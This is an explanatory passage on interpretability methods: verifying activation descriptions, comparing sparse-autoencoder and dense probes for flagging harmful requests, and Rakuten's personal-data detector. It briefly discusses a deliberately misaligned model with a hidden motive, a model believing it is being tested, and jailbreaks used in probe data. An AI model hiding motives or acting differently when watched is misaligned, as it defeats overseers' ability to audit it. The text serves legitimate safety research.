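Good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but some of its sentences may still be false. The verbaliser might include a false detail that does not worsen reconstruction, or the two models might develop a private code in which "rabbit" stands for something else. Anthropic notes that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations even though training rewarded only reconstruction. This is weak evidence that they are accurate, because language models write plausible text about almost anything.

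An analyst can test individual claims in a description by deleting them. Suppose a description contains the claims "the next line will end in *rabbit*" and "the tone is comic", and the reconstruction recovers 70 per cent of the variance. If deleting the first claim lowers this to 62 per cent and deleting the second changes nothing, only the first contributes to the reconstruction. The analyst can also have another model paraphrase the description, to check that its wording isn't a private code for passing information to the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is just as good, it depends on the description's meaning rather than its exact words.

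Comparing the verbaliser with a language model given only the prompt also helps. A good reader might guess "rabbit" from the first line of the couplet, and could guess that a benchmark prompt is a test. The NLA is worth using only if its descriptions predict the model's behaviour better than such guesses do. This is easy to check for the couplet because the next line shows which word the model used.

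Researchers can also create a case with a known answer. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to be misaligned and had AI agents investigate what was wrong with it. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Noqta puts their success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for the baselines. If these figures are right, agents with NLAs still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts, so failing to find a hidden motive is poor evidence that there isn't one. Deliberately trained faults may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

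The best way to test a claim about an ordinary model is to intervene. If the claim is that Claude believes it is being tested, an analyst can change this part of the description to "this is a real user", run both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude should then behave as it does with real users. If its behaviour does not change, either the description was wrong or the belief did not affect what Claude did. The analyst should also make an unrelated edit of similar size as a control, because any large enough change to an activation can alter a model's behaviour.

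## Detecting harmful requests with sparse autoencoder features

A company that runs a chatbot may want to detect requests for help with something dangerous. It can train a probe on the chatbot's activations, using either the whole activation or only a few SAE features, such as those for weapons or violence. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of these options on the chat version of Google's open language model Gemma 2 9B.

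They had put a lot of work into SAEs but couldn't check whether the features matched the concepts the network uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. So they looked for a practical task where good features should help.

### Why a few features might generalise better

A probe on the raw activation is dense, meaning that it gives some weight to every number x_j in the activation. A sparse SAE probe gives weight only to a small set K of features:

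dense score = Σ w_j x_j + b, over all j

sparse score = Σ a_i f_i(x) + b, over the features i in K

A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. If the harmful examples are all instructions and many of the harmless ones are questions, the probe may partly learn to detect questions. It will then do worse on harmful requests phrased as questions. More examples from the same sources won't correct this, because the harmful and harmless ones will differ in the same way.

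Smith and colleagues thought a sparse probe might avoid this problem. They assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE has a feature or a small group of features for each. A probe limited to a few features would rely on these rather than on coincidental patterns in the training data. They expected the dense probe to do at least as well on data from the training distribution, but thought the sparse probe might do better after a distribution shift.

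They later acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that features can also represent accidental differences between the training examples. If a feature for question marks separates those examples best, even a probe with a single feature will use it.

### The training data and the unfamiliar test set

The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. Smith and colleagues made the task harder by adding jailbreaks (text meant to get a model past its safety training) to harmful requests. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in that text. The label describes what the user wants, so a harmful request is still labeled harmful even if the jailbreak works and the model complies.

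They built the unfamiliar test set from other collections, including harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, and added jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from the training data. They tended to keep the stronger jailbreaks for this test. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar test set 3,850.

The labels took little effort, because they came with the collections or followed from how Smith and colleagues had altered the requests. But researchers assembled the unfamiliar set, and it does not reproduce the mix of requests a chatbot receives.

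### Results on Gemma

| Probe | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, raw activation | AUC 1.0 | AUC above 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | too weak to fit the training set | below the dense probe |
| About 20 SAE features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense, activation rebuilt by the SAE | 0.002 below the raw activation | 0.048 below the raw activation |

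The prediction was wrong, and the sparse probes generalised worse than the dense one, although about 20 features were enough for the familiar data. The exact size of the remaining gap is unclear because Smith and colleagues show the sparse results as curves and describe the gap as small in one place and distinct in another.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the chat model's own replies. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave similar results. Adding the probe's training prompts to the chat data made no significant difference, which suggests that a shortage of harmful requests was not the SAEs' only problem. But Smith and colleagues warn that their measurements may be too noisy to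 reveal small improvements.

The last row of the table shows that imperfect reconstruction hardly reduced a dense probe's performance on familiar data, but the drop was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards information about harmful intent. The rebuilt activations may instead keep that information, while a probe trained on them learns a direction that transfers less well. They could distinguish these explanations by fitting a new probe to rebuilt activations from half of the unfamiliar set and testing it on the other half.

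The dense probe's near-perfect score also left SAE features almost no room to do better. Their failure still matters, because Smith and colleagues would have counted a close result as encouraging, but a task on which the dense probe struggled would have been a fairer test of the hypothesis.

An AUC of 0.999 doesn't guarantee a good filter. Harmful requests are rare, so if even one in a thousand harmless requests scores high, those false alarms could outnumber the harmful requests.

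### A feature for question marks

SAE features did help find faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues checked the examples and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They also noticed differences in formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets, and made the two collections more uniform before the final comparison.

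This helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison therefore understates the usefulness of SAEs. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with dense probes alone, unless they had read through the data. Because the problem was in the data rather than the network, an engineer could use one model's SAE to find it before training a probe on another model.

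### A test on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit dense probes, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including recognising front-page headlines, identifying basketball players and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

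Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples. The competing methods used raw activations and ranged from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks.

#### Adding one more method to the toolkit

With so many methods and datasets, SAE probes are bound to win somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined an engineer who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best validation score and then uses it on new data. They measured what this engineer would gain from having SAE probes as well:

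gain = test AUC of the method chosen with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method chosen without them

Adding SAE probes to the options can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The engineer would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and lose 0.02 on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

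Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful under four difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data.** They reduced the training set to as few as two examples. SAE probes brought no average gain at any size.
- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Again, there was no average gain.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage on average.
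- **Covariate shift.** They changed the kind of input on eight tasks, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generalised better overall.

The range of tasks makes this stronger evidence than the DeepMind experiment. But it still covers only one way of using SAEs, with activations mostly from one layer and one token. A concept that takes many features to represent at that layer might take only a few at another.

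#### A feature that knew only English

One of the eight shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE feature automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French, although its label is not specific to any language.

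They also tested whether accidental features explained the poor generalisation. On three tasks, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the top eight features and OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on two of the tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant features that did not carry over to the new data, like the one for living rooms. The sparse-probe hypothesis did not account for this kind of failure, since a small set of sensible features helps little if each works only on familiar data.

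#### Stronger baselines

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes in detecting biological misuse. Their probes used each feature's highest value in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest value on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent.

But the dense probes in this comparison still saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues gave them access to the whole prompt with an attention probe, which learns two vectors, q and v:

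score = Σ softmax(x_t · q) (x_t · v), over all tokens t

The vector v gives each token a score, and q determines how much that score counts. With this method available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent. More than half of the apparent improvement had come from reading more of the prompt, which does not require an SAE.

Simple probes could also reveal faults in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which showed the same fault.

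The second example was CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical. Logistic regression revealed similar errors. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of 1,000 labels. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13 per cent, so some of the models' disagreements are probably mistakes.

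Across all the sentences, the single feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate. The single feature was more accurate on the sentences where the vote differed from the label, but this doesn't necessarily show an advantage for SAEs, because selecting those sentences favours any classifier that often departs from the labels.

SAEs still have a practical advantage because websites such as Neuronpedia already describe their features. An SAE's separate features can also reveal several faults at once, whereas a linear probe combines everything it has learned into one direction.

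Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs and found that newer ones performed slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that a version of this probing test was the most reliable SAE measure it examined, but that even this test had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design. The test could therefore miss a real improvement.

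### Mixed results on unanswerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for single features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, a concept that varies more between datasets. They chose the features on SQuAD, where a passage may or may not contain the answer to a question, and tested them on four other datasets.

On SQuAD, the best features were right about 80 per cent of the time and linear probes about 90 per cent. Neither method was consistently better on the other datasets. A few features matched the linear probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD but did badly on yes-or-no questions. The linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities, where some features did well. Combining several features improved the results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the others.

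The search on SQuAD missed features that worked well on some of the other datasets. The concept may be as much the cause as the SAEs. A SQuAD question is unanswerable if the passage lacks the answer, an equation if it contains an undefined variable, and a question about someone's age if the model has never heard of the person. People call all three "unanswerable", but a network may not represent them in the same way.

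### What the failures say about SAEs

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority while keeping SAEs as a tool. Their decision also drew on disappointing results in other tasks and on known faults of SAEs, including missing features. (The instability of features between training runs is a further difficulty.)

Neel Nanda, who co-authored both the DeepMind study and the one on 113 datasets, argued that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap means the SAE did not find the right concepts. In his view, either the SAEs are poor or "harmful intent" isn't a real concept in the network, and both possibilities count against SAEs as a practical tool, because people need to detect harmful intent and a linear probe can do it.

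Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect SAE, with no missing features and every feature understandable, might not produce probes that generalise better. It would still have a feature for question marks, and a probe trained on flawed data could still rely on it. The experiment therefore tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly. Smith and colleagues partly concede this, writing that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should do better.

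Nanda's conclusion holds for anyone who is choosing a detector and has labelled examples to train it on. Marks is right that we can't use the same result to judge how well an SAE has captured the network's concepts.

#### Whether a probe explains anything

Marks also objects to treating the comparison between probes and SAEs as one between two interpretability methods. If engineers use a probe only to classify inputs and never examine its direction, he counts it as an ordinary classifier that takes activations as input. A dense probe gives a request a score but doesn't explain why it flagged the request. Its success then suggests that some tasks need less interpretability than researchers had thought, which is a broader conclusion than that SAEs perform worse than probes.

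The same probe can become an interpretability tool if someone examines what it has learned. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe over millions of tokens and found that it had picked up on punctuation. Marks accepts that this use is arguably interpretability.

Marks thinks a fairer test would have people choose which features a probe may use, based on what the features mean. The pruning experiment with o1 was a small test of this kind, with a language model choosing instead of a person, and it produced modest gains. Marks expects the approach to help most where nobody can collect data that separates the right concept from a misleading one. His example is a classifier that predicts professions from biographies and has learned to rely on gender. People can remove the gender features without examples labelled by gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well in that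 case, which makes the demonstration less impressive.

#### Harmful by whose definition

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested that the network may represent a concept close but not identical to harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that captured this concept perfectly would still score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels.

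Suppose the network's concept covers physical danger but not malicious rumours. If rumours make up 2 per cent of the harmful training requests, a feature for the concept catches the other 98 per cent. But in a new dataset where rumours make up 30 per cent of the harmful requests, the feature misses all of that 30 per cent. A dense probe can learn to detect rumours from the few dozen labelled examples, so it may miss fewer harmful requests in the new dataset.

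In this example, the feature describes the network correctly but makes a poor filter. The commenter proposed predicting what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of a benchmark's labels. If SAE features predicted refusals better than they predicted harm, that would support the idea of a mismatch. Smith and colleagues deliberately separated harm from refusal, so their results can't settle this.

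### Evidence from 2026

Later studies have made the dense probe look less dependable without making SAE probes look better. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reported that probes for harmful inputs were more than 98 per cent accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. These figures do not directly contradict an AUC of 0.999, because accuracy can fall sharply when a change in the data moves all the scores past a fixed threshold, even if harmful inputs still rank above harmless ones.

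In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used AUC and still found a large drop on new datasets. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets of harmful requests, other attacks on language models and harmless text. He repeatedly trained a probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on raw activations had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets. On left-out datasets, their AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.838 for probes on SAE features.

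Fomin left out one dataset at a time and trained a dense probe on the others. When the omitted dataset was HarmBench, the source of the harmful training examples in the DeepMind study, the probe's accuracy on it was only 43 per cent at the last token of the user's message and 65 per cent at the last token before the model's reply. The DeepMind study's near-perfect result may therefore owe a lot to careful data cleaning and to training examples that broadly resembled the test examples.

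Fomin also measured how much each SAE feature depended on a particular dataset. If w_j is the feature's weight in the full probe and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, its retention is

r_j = the lowest value of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j over all datasets i

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.1. By this measure, 28 to 44 per cent of the top features were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets. This may be an overestimate, because weight can move between two similar features when the data change, even if both are relevant. But the result contradicts the original hope that a probe built on interpretable features would avoid such shortcuts.

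Two other studies tried to repair the SAEs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaced 30 per cent of the words or word pieces in the SAE's training text with an ellipsis. This breaks up words that usually occur together, so the SAE is less likely to merge their concepts. The masking improved the average AUC on the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues by 1.48 percentage points for a small model, Pythia 160M, and by 2.4 points for Gemma 2 2B, but raw activations remained better for both models.

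Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, blame the directions that SAEs learn, not the idea of sparse features. In simulations where they knew the true directions, an algorithm that searched for the few concepts that best explained each activation recovered them almost perfectly, even when the concepts appeared in new combinations. The same algorithm did not help much with an SAE's directions, because many of them were wrong.

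They also tested an older method of learning directions on text from eight datasets. With Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 95.79 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.62 for raw activations and 94.63 for an SAE. This shows that sparse features can match a dense probe on real activations, but the training and test texts came from the same sources. In the simulations, the method also failed to learn good directions once there were thousands of concepts. Nobody has shown that the older method would detect harmful requests better after a distribution shift.

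The most favourable result for SAEs comes from a task with no harmful training examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains detectors on safe inputs alone, then flags inputs that differ from them. On models with at least eight billion parameters, switching one such detector from raw activations to SAE features raised its average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806. An ordinary probe can't be trained for this task because it needs both safe and harmful examples. The score is well below what labelled data usually make possible, but it supports using SAEs to detect threats for which nobody has collected examples. When labels are available, whether to use SAE features still depends on the task, and a comparison at Rakuten favoured them for detecting personal data.

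## Detecting personal data at Rakuten, from synthetic text to real messages

Rakuten, a large Japanese online retailer, lets customers write to AI agents, and some of their messages contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. Rakuten wanted to remove this personal data before sending messages to the companies that supply its language models. It built a detector with Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. Rakuten and Goodfire staff published the results in October 2025 in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*.

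A language model wrote all the detector's training messages, in English and Japanese, because training on customers' messages would have used the data that Rakuten wanted to protect. The detector then had to work on real messages, which Goodfire could not see. Goodfire doesn't say who labelled the real messages for the final test.

### A label for every token

Rakuten needed to remove personal data from a message and keep the rest, as Mark Bissell of Goodfire explained in the Latent Space podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026). A single label for the whole message would not allow this, so the detector labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

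It uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta that runs alongside the model answering the customer. Each message goes through four steps:

1. A program splits the message into chunks of at most 128 tokens, which overlapped by 32 tokens in the tests. Short chunks limit the effect of message length on the activations.
2. Llama processes each chunk, and the program records the activation h of every token after layer 12, a list of 4,096 numbers.
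3. The encoder of an SAE turns h into the strengths z of 32,768 features and keeps only the strongest: z = TopK(W h), where W holds the encoder's weights.
4. A classifier uses z to choose one of the five labels.

Goodfire had already trained the SAE on unlabelled English and Japanese web text, so only the classifier was trained on the synthetic messages. Llama doesn't generate an answer, which keeps the cost down. Goodfire describes the two models as running in parallel, but keeping the names in a message from reaching the main model still requires running the detector first.

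For the classifier, Goodfire tried logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests, each to a single input. A random forest averages many such trees, while XGBoost adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. Goodfire chose a random forest for the SAE features and XGBoost for the raw activations because they gave the best results. It also tested a random forest on the raw activations.

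The comparison also included attention probes, which took either raw activations or SAE features as input, and DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the same task.

### Exact and partial matches

The main measure was recall, the share of items such as names and addresses that a method finds. Goodfire counted an exact match if the method marked precisely the right tokens, and a partial match if it marked at least half of them as personal data of any kind. The example below applies these rules to a ten-token address.

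| Tokens marked | Exact match | Partial match | Tokens left in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | yes | yes | 0 |
| All ten and the word after them | no | yes | 0 |
| Six of the ten | no | yes | 4 |
| Four of the ten | no | no | 6 |

Neither measure shows exactly how much personal data the detector would miss. Marking an extra word fails the exact test but doesn't harm privacy, and a partial match can leave a house number in the message. A privacy team would also want to know how many entries the detector covers completely, even if it marks extra words.

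Goodfire compared the methods on three test sets. The first contained synthetic messages like those used for training. The second mixed such messages with others that matched real messages more closely in format and in how often each kind of personal data appears. The third contained real messages, which varied more in format and length.

The SAE probe had higher recall than the raw-activation probes and both attention probes, and it lost much less of its performance on the real messages than the raw-activation probes did. It tied with DeBERTa on exact matches but did worse on partial ones. Goodfire presents these results only in charts.

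DeBERTa's result is hard to reconcile with the claim of "best-in-class recall" in Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, which was written for potential customers. DeBERTa may do well because it uses the words on both sides of a token, whereas Llama's activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Llama's activation for "Washington" is therefore the same whether or not the next word is "Avenue".

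Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice. It argues for probes because a company already running Llama can add another detector at almost no cost and without affecting the existing ones. This makes sense for a company with dozens of things to detect, but one that only wants to find four kinds of personal data would have little reason to run an eight-billion-parameter model when a smaller one does at least as well.

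### The same model, prompted and probed

Companies often use a language model as a judge by describing the task in a prompt and reading its answer. When Goodfire did this with Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 51 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the SAE probe on the same model. F1 combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, with recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With an F1 of 96 per cent, recall could be anywhere from 92.3 to 100 per cent, so the detector might miss as many as one entry in 13 or almost none. That is a large difference for Rakuten. The text does not say which test set the two F1 scores come from.

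The gap shows that Llama's activations contain much more information about personal data than its answers do. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, which give much more guidance than a prompt does. Goodfire also used the base version of Llama for most of its experiments, and base models are not trained to follow instructions. If Goodfire prompted this version too, as its phrase "the exact same model" suggests, a low score is not surprising.

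Prompted models often score low when they have to mark the exact characters. In *ReCoPII* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was the best of three prompted models, with an F1 of 60.7 per cent on synthetic documents. Adding three worked examples from another dataset reduced this to 51.2 per cent, although such examples improved the models' scores on the dataset they came from. This test was harder than Rakuten's because it covered 19 kinds of personal data and penalised models for marking details that could safely stay.

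Goodfire found that two larger models performed about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. (The account for customers gives a range of 15 to 500 times.) Goodfire compared the probe's cost only with that of prompted models, so the comparison doesn't show how much Rakuten would have saved or lost by using DeBERTa.

#### Simple rules as a baseline

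Phone numbers and email addresses follow patterns that a program can search for without a language model. Goodfire reports no baseline of this kind, but *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested Presidio and a prompted small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on untidy English text with typos, abbreviations and some words from other languages. Presidio is a free Microsoft tool that combines search patterns with the name recogniser SpaCy. The table gives recall on this text for the four types of data that Rakuten wanted to find.

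| Type | SpaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 95.1% | 95.1% | 77.7% |
| Email addresses | – | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | – | 76.3% | 100% |
| Street addresses | – | – | 98.1% |

Any overlap of the right type counts as a success in these figures, so they are not comparable with Goodfire's. They still suggest that a combination of cheap tools would be a serious competitor, at least in English. Recall was imperfect even for email addresses, which have a rigid format.

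Zafar and Nowaczyk filled hand-written templates with invented details. SpaCy's recall for locations fell from 72.5 per cent on tidy text to 45.7 per cent, partly because it did not recognise invented towns such as "Kellieborough". Real customers would name real towns, so synthetic text can understate a detector's performance as well as overstate it.

### Why SAE features helped here

In earlier studies, probes on SAE features usually did worse than probes on raw activations, especially after a distribution shift. Goodfire suggests four reasons for the different result at Rakuten: an unusually large shift, a small SAE, the classification of single tokens, and the Japanese text. Goodfire did not design its experiments to isolate each reason, but the results are evidence that some of them are not the whole explanation.

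#### The shift from synthetic to real text

The large shift from synthetic to real messages cannot fully explain the SAE probes' advantage, because they also beat raw-activation probes on synthetic messages like those used for training, both in Japanese and in both languages combined. The shift may still have increased that advantage, since the raw-activation probes' performance dropped more on real messages.

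How large the shift is depends partly on the synthetic text. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on up to 590 synthetic conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. Checkervarty described how the AUC grows with the number n of training examples by the curve

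A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where L and U are the lower and upper levels, k sets the steepness, and m is the number of examples that brings half of the possible gain. If the training examples were of the same kind as the test examples, the median m was only 7 to 11 for all three concepts.

Probes trained on one kind of example worked better on other kinds for some concepts than for others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for following instructions. With the full mixture of kinds, the median m was 22 for high-stakes situations and 164 for instructions. Adding more examples of one kind therefore doesn't make up well for leaving out another.

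These concepts apply to whole conversations, so the numbers may not hold for names and addresses. But Goodfire could run the same test without seeing any customer's message, by checking whether a probe trained on addresses in order forms also works on addresses in casual chat. If it fails, the training set needs both. Goodfire had already written messages that imitated Rakuten's real ones, but used them only for testing. Training on them might have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of probe.

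#### The size of the SAE

Goodfire's SAE had eight features for every number in the activation, whereas most earlier studies used 32. A larger SAE tends to split concepts into narrower features. It might have separate features for European names, Japanese names in Latin letters and Japanese names in Japanese characters. If the training messages contain few names of one type, the classifier may not learn to use the feature for that type.

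This is plausible, but Goodfire does not report a comparison of SAEs that differ only in size. In the test with only Japanese text, the SAE had 32 features per number, and a probe on its features still beat one on the raw activations, so an SAE does not have to be small to have an advantage on synthetic text. It is unclear whether a small SAE helps on real messages. The Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and a slightly different type of SAE.

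#### Single tokens

Goodfire classified only single tokens, so its experiments can't show whether SAE features would have done worse on whole messages. On English text, SAE probes did not beat probes on raw activations, so classifying tokens isn't enough to give SAE features an advantage.

Classifying individual tokens makes one part of the comparison fairer. The SAE probe and the raw-activation probes both classified each token using only that token's activation, so neither could gain by using more of the prompt, as some SAE probes did in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues.

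#### Japanese text

The language explanation has the most support, since SAE features helped with Japanese but not with English. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, so its raw activations may be harder for a classifier to use. But language was not the only difference between the tests. Goodfire trained a separate SAE for each language, on different layers and with different sizes, and the Japanese test used the version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

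If languages share features, English examples could help a classifier with Japanese. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that features for toxic text were partly shared across languages, most clearly in the middle layers, and that this sharing allowed some transfer between languages. The detector also uses a middle layer, though nobody has shown that features for names or addresses are similarly shared. A probe on raw activations could also benefit from whatever the languages share.

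Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested classifiers based on SAE features on toxic text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. The classifiers worked best when trained and tested in the same language, and those trained on English did moderately worse in the other languages. For a new market, Rakuten should therefore generate training messages in the local language rather than rely on English ones.

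Gallifant and colleagues also found that SAE features beat raw activations on several safety tasks. But their SAE classifiers added up the features over all tokens, while the probe on raw activations used only the last token, so the advantage may have come from the extra tokens. The result therefore doesn't settle whether SAE features help only when the language is unfamiliar.

### Noisy labels and the choice of classifier

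In the podcast interview, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, gave noise in Rakuten's training data as another explanation. She said that probes on raw activations had done better than SAE probes in many other cases, where Goodfire had good data. The admission is credible because Goodfire promotes SAEs. It suggests that the published case was one of the more favourable to SAEs, and so not a good guide to how they would do on an average task.

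*SynthSAEBench* (2026) fits Deng's account. It tests SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known, so the labels contain no errors. Logistic regression on the activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

Goodfire tested the effect of label noise by mislabelling between 1 and 50 per cent of the training data. SAE probes generally did better than raw-activation probes, even in English. But the errors only replaced one kind of personal data with another, such as labelling a phone number as an address, and a filter would remove the number in either case. The experiment did not include the more dangerous error of labelling a name as ordinary text.

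Kantamneni and colleagues had found no average advantage for SAE probes when labels were noisy. One difference is that they compared an SAE probe with logistic regression, while Goodfire used random forests for every probe in its noise test except the Japanese raw-activation probe, which used XGBoost. XGBoost fits each new tree to the errors left by earlier ones, so it can easily learn wrong labels.

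The choice of classifier may also explain part of the main result. Decision trees test one input at a time, which suits SAE features but not raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many numbers. For example, the sum of two of those numbers, x₁ and x₂, might indicate a name. Names might have the values (1, 1) in synthetic text and (0, 2) in real messages, while other words have (0, 0) in both.

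A tree trained on the synthetic text might learn only to check whether x₁ is above 0.5, and would then miss every real name. If an SAE has a feature equal to x₁ + x₂, a tree can use it to find the names in both sets. But a linear probe would also find them without an SAE, by flagging any token with x₁ + x₂ above 1.

Goodfire tried logistic regression and found that XGBoost worked better on raw activations, but it doesn't say whether it compared them on synthetic or real messages. If it used synthetic messages, logistic regression might still have worked better on real ones. Consistent with this possibility, the attention probes, whose final step is linear, held up better on real messages than the tree-based probes on raw activations.

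However, they still did worse than the SAE probe, even though Goodfire had trained them to give more weight to rare classes, which should have improved their recall. The attention probe on SAE features also did worse than the random forest on SAE features, so the classifier mattered even with the same SAE.

A fairer test would train logistic regression on both kinds of input, with the same treatment of rare classes, and compare the results on the real messages. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of matching, in which researchers keep the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same while varying factors such as the features and the classifier's capacity. No independent team has repeated the Rakuten comparison, which is difficult to do because the messages are private.

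### What the features stand for

If people can understand the features an SAE probe uses, those features could be used to explain its decisions. Goodfire says the features its detector uses are "very interpretable" but does not report results showing this. The published evidence therefore supports the detector's accuracy but not an explanation of how it works.

Reading the features would be especially useful when the training data is synthetic. A language model generating customer messages may reuse the same few surnames, or always write "my phone number is" before a number. If an engineer saw that an important feature responded to that phrase and not to the number, they could correct the training messages before the detector missed numbers that customers typed without the phrase.

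A random forest makes this harder than a linear probe would, because its trees can combine many features in different ways. The names of the most important features would still give engineers some idea of what to check.

### The deployment and other practical tasks

Rakuten deployed the SAE probe, which Goodfire called the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a safeguard for language models. In a February 2026 interview, Deng said the detector was checking all user queries every day. She gave no error rates from live use, which would show whether its performance has held up as customers' messages change. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the deployment's success and announced a $150 million funding round in the same interview.

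That month, Goodfire also discontinued its public SAE demo and API, according to a notice on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The notice doesn't mention Rakuten, which has a custom system, so it isn't evidence that Rakuten's detector has been switched off.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) reports that simple classifiers using SAE features detected security flaws in Java code better than fine-tuned models did. At Rakuten, the fine-tuned model was at least as good as the classifiers using SAE features. The Java result does not show that SAE features were better than the raw activations they came from.

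An earlier project, Sieve, addressed a problem at Benchify, a company that used a language model to write software tests. The model kept using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, despite instructions not to. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *sieve coding*, trained SAEs on one billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their program intervened only when a feature for regular expressions became active, reducing the corresponding part of the activation.

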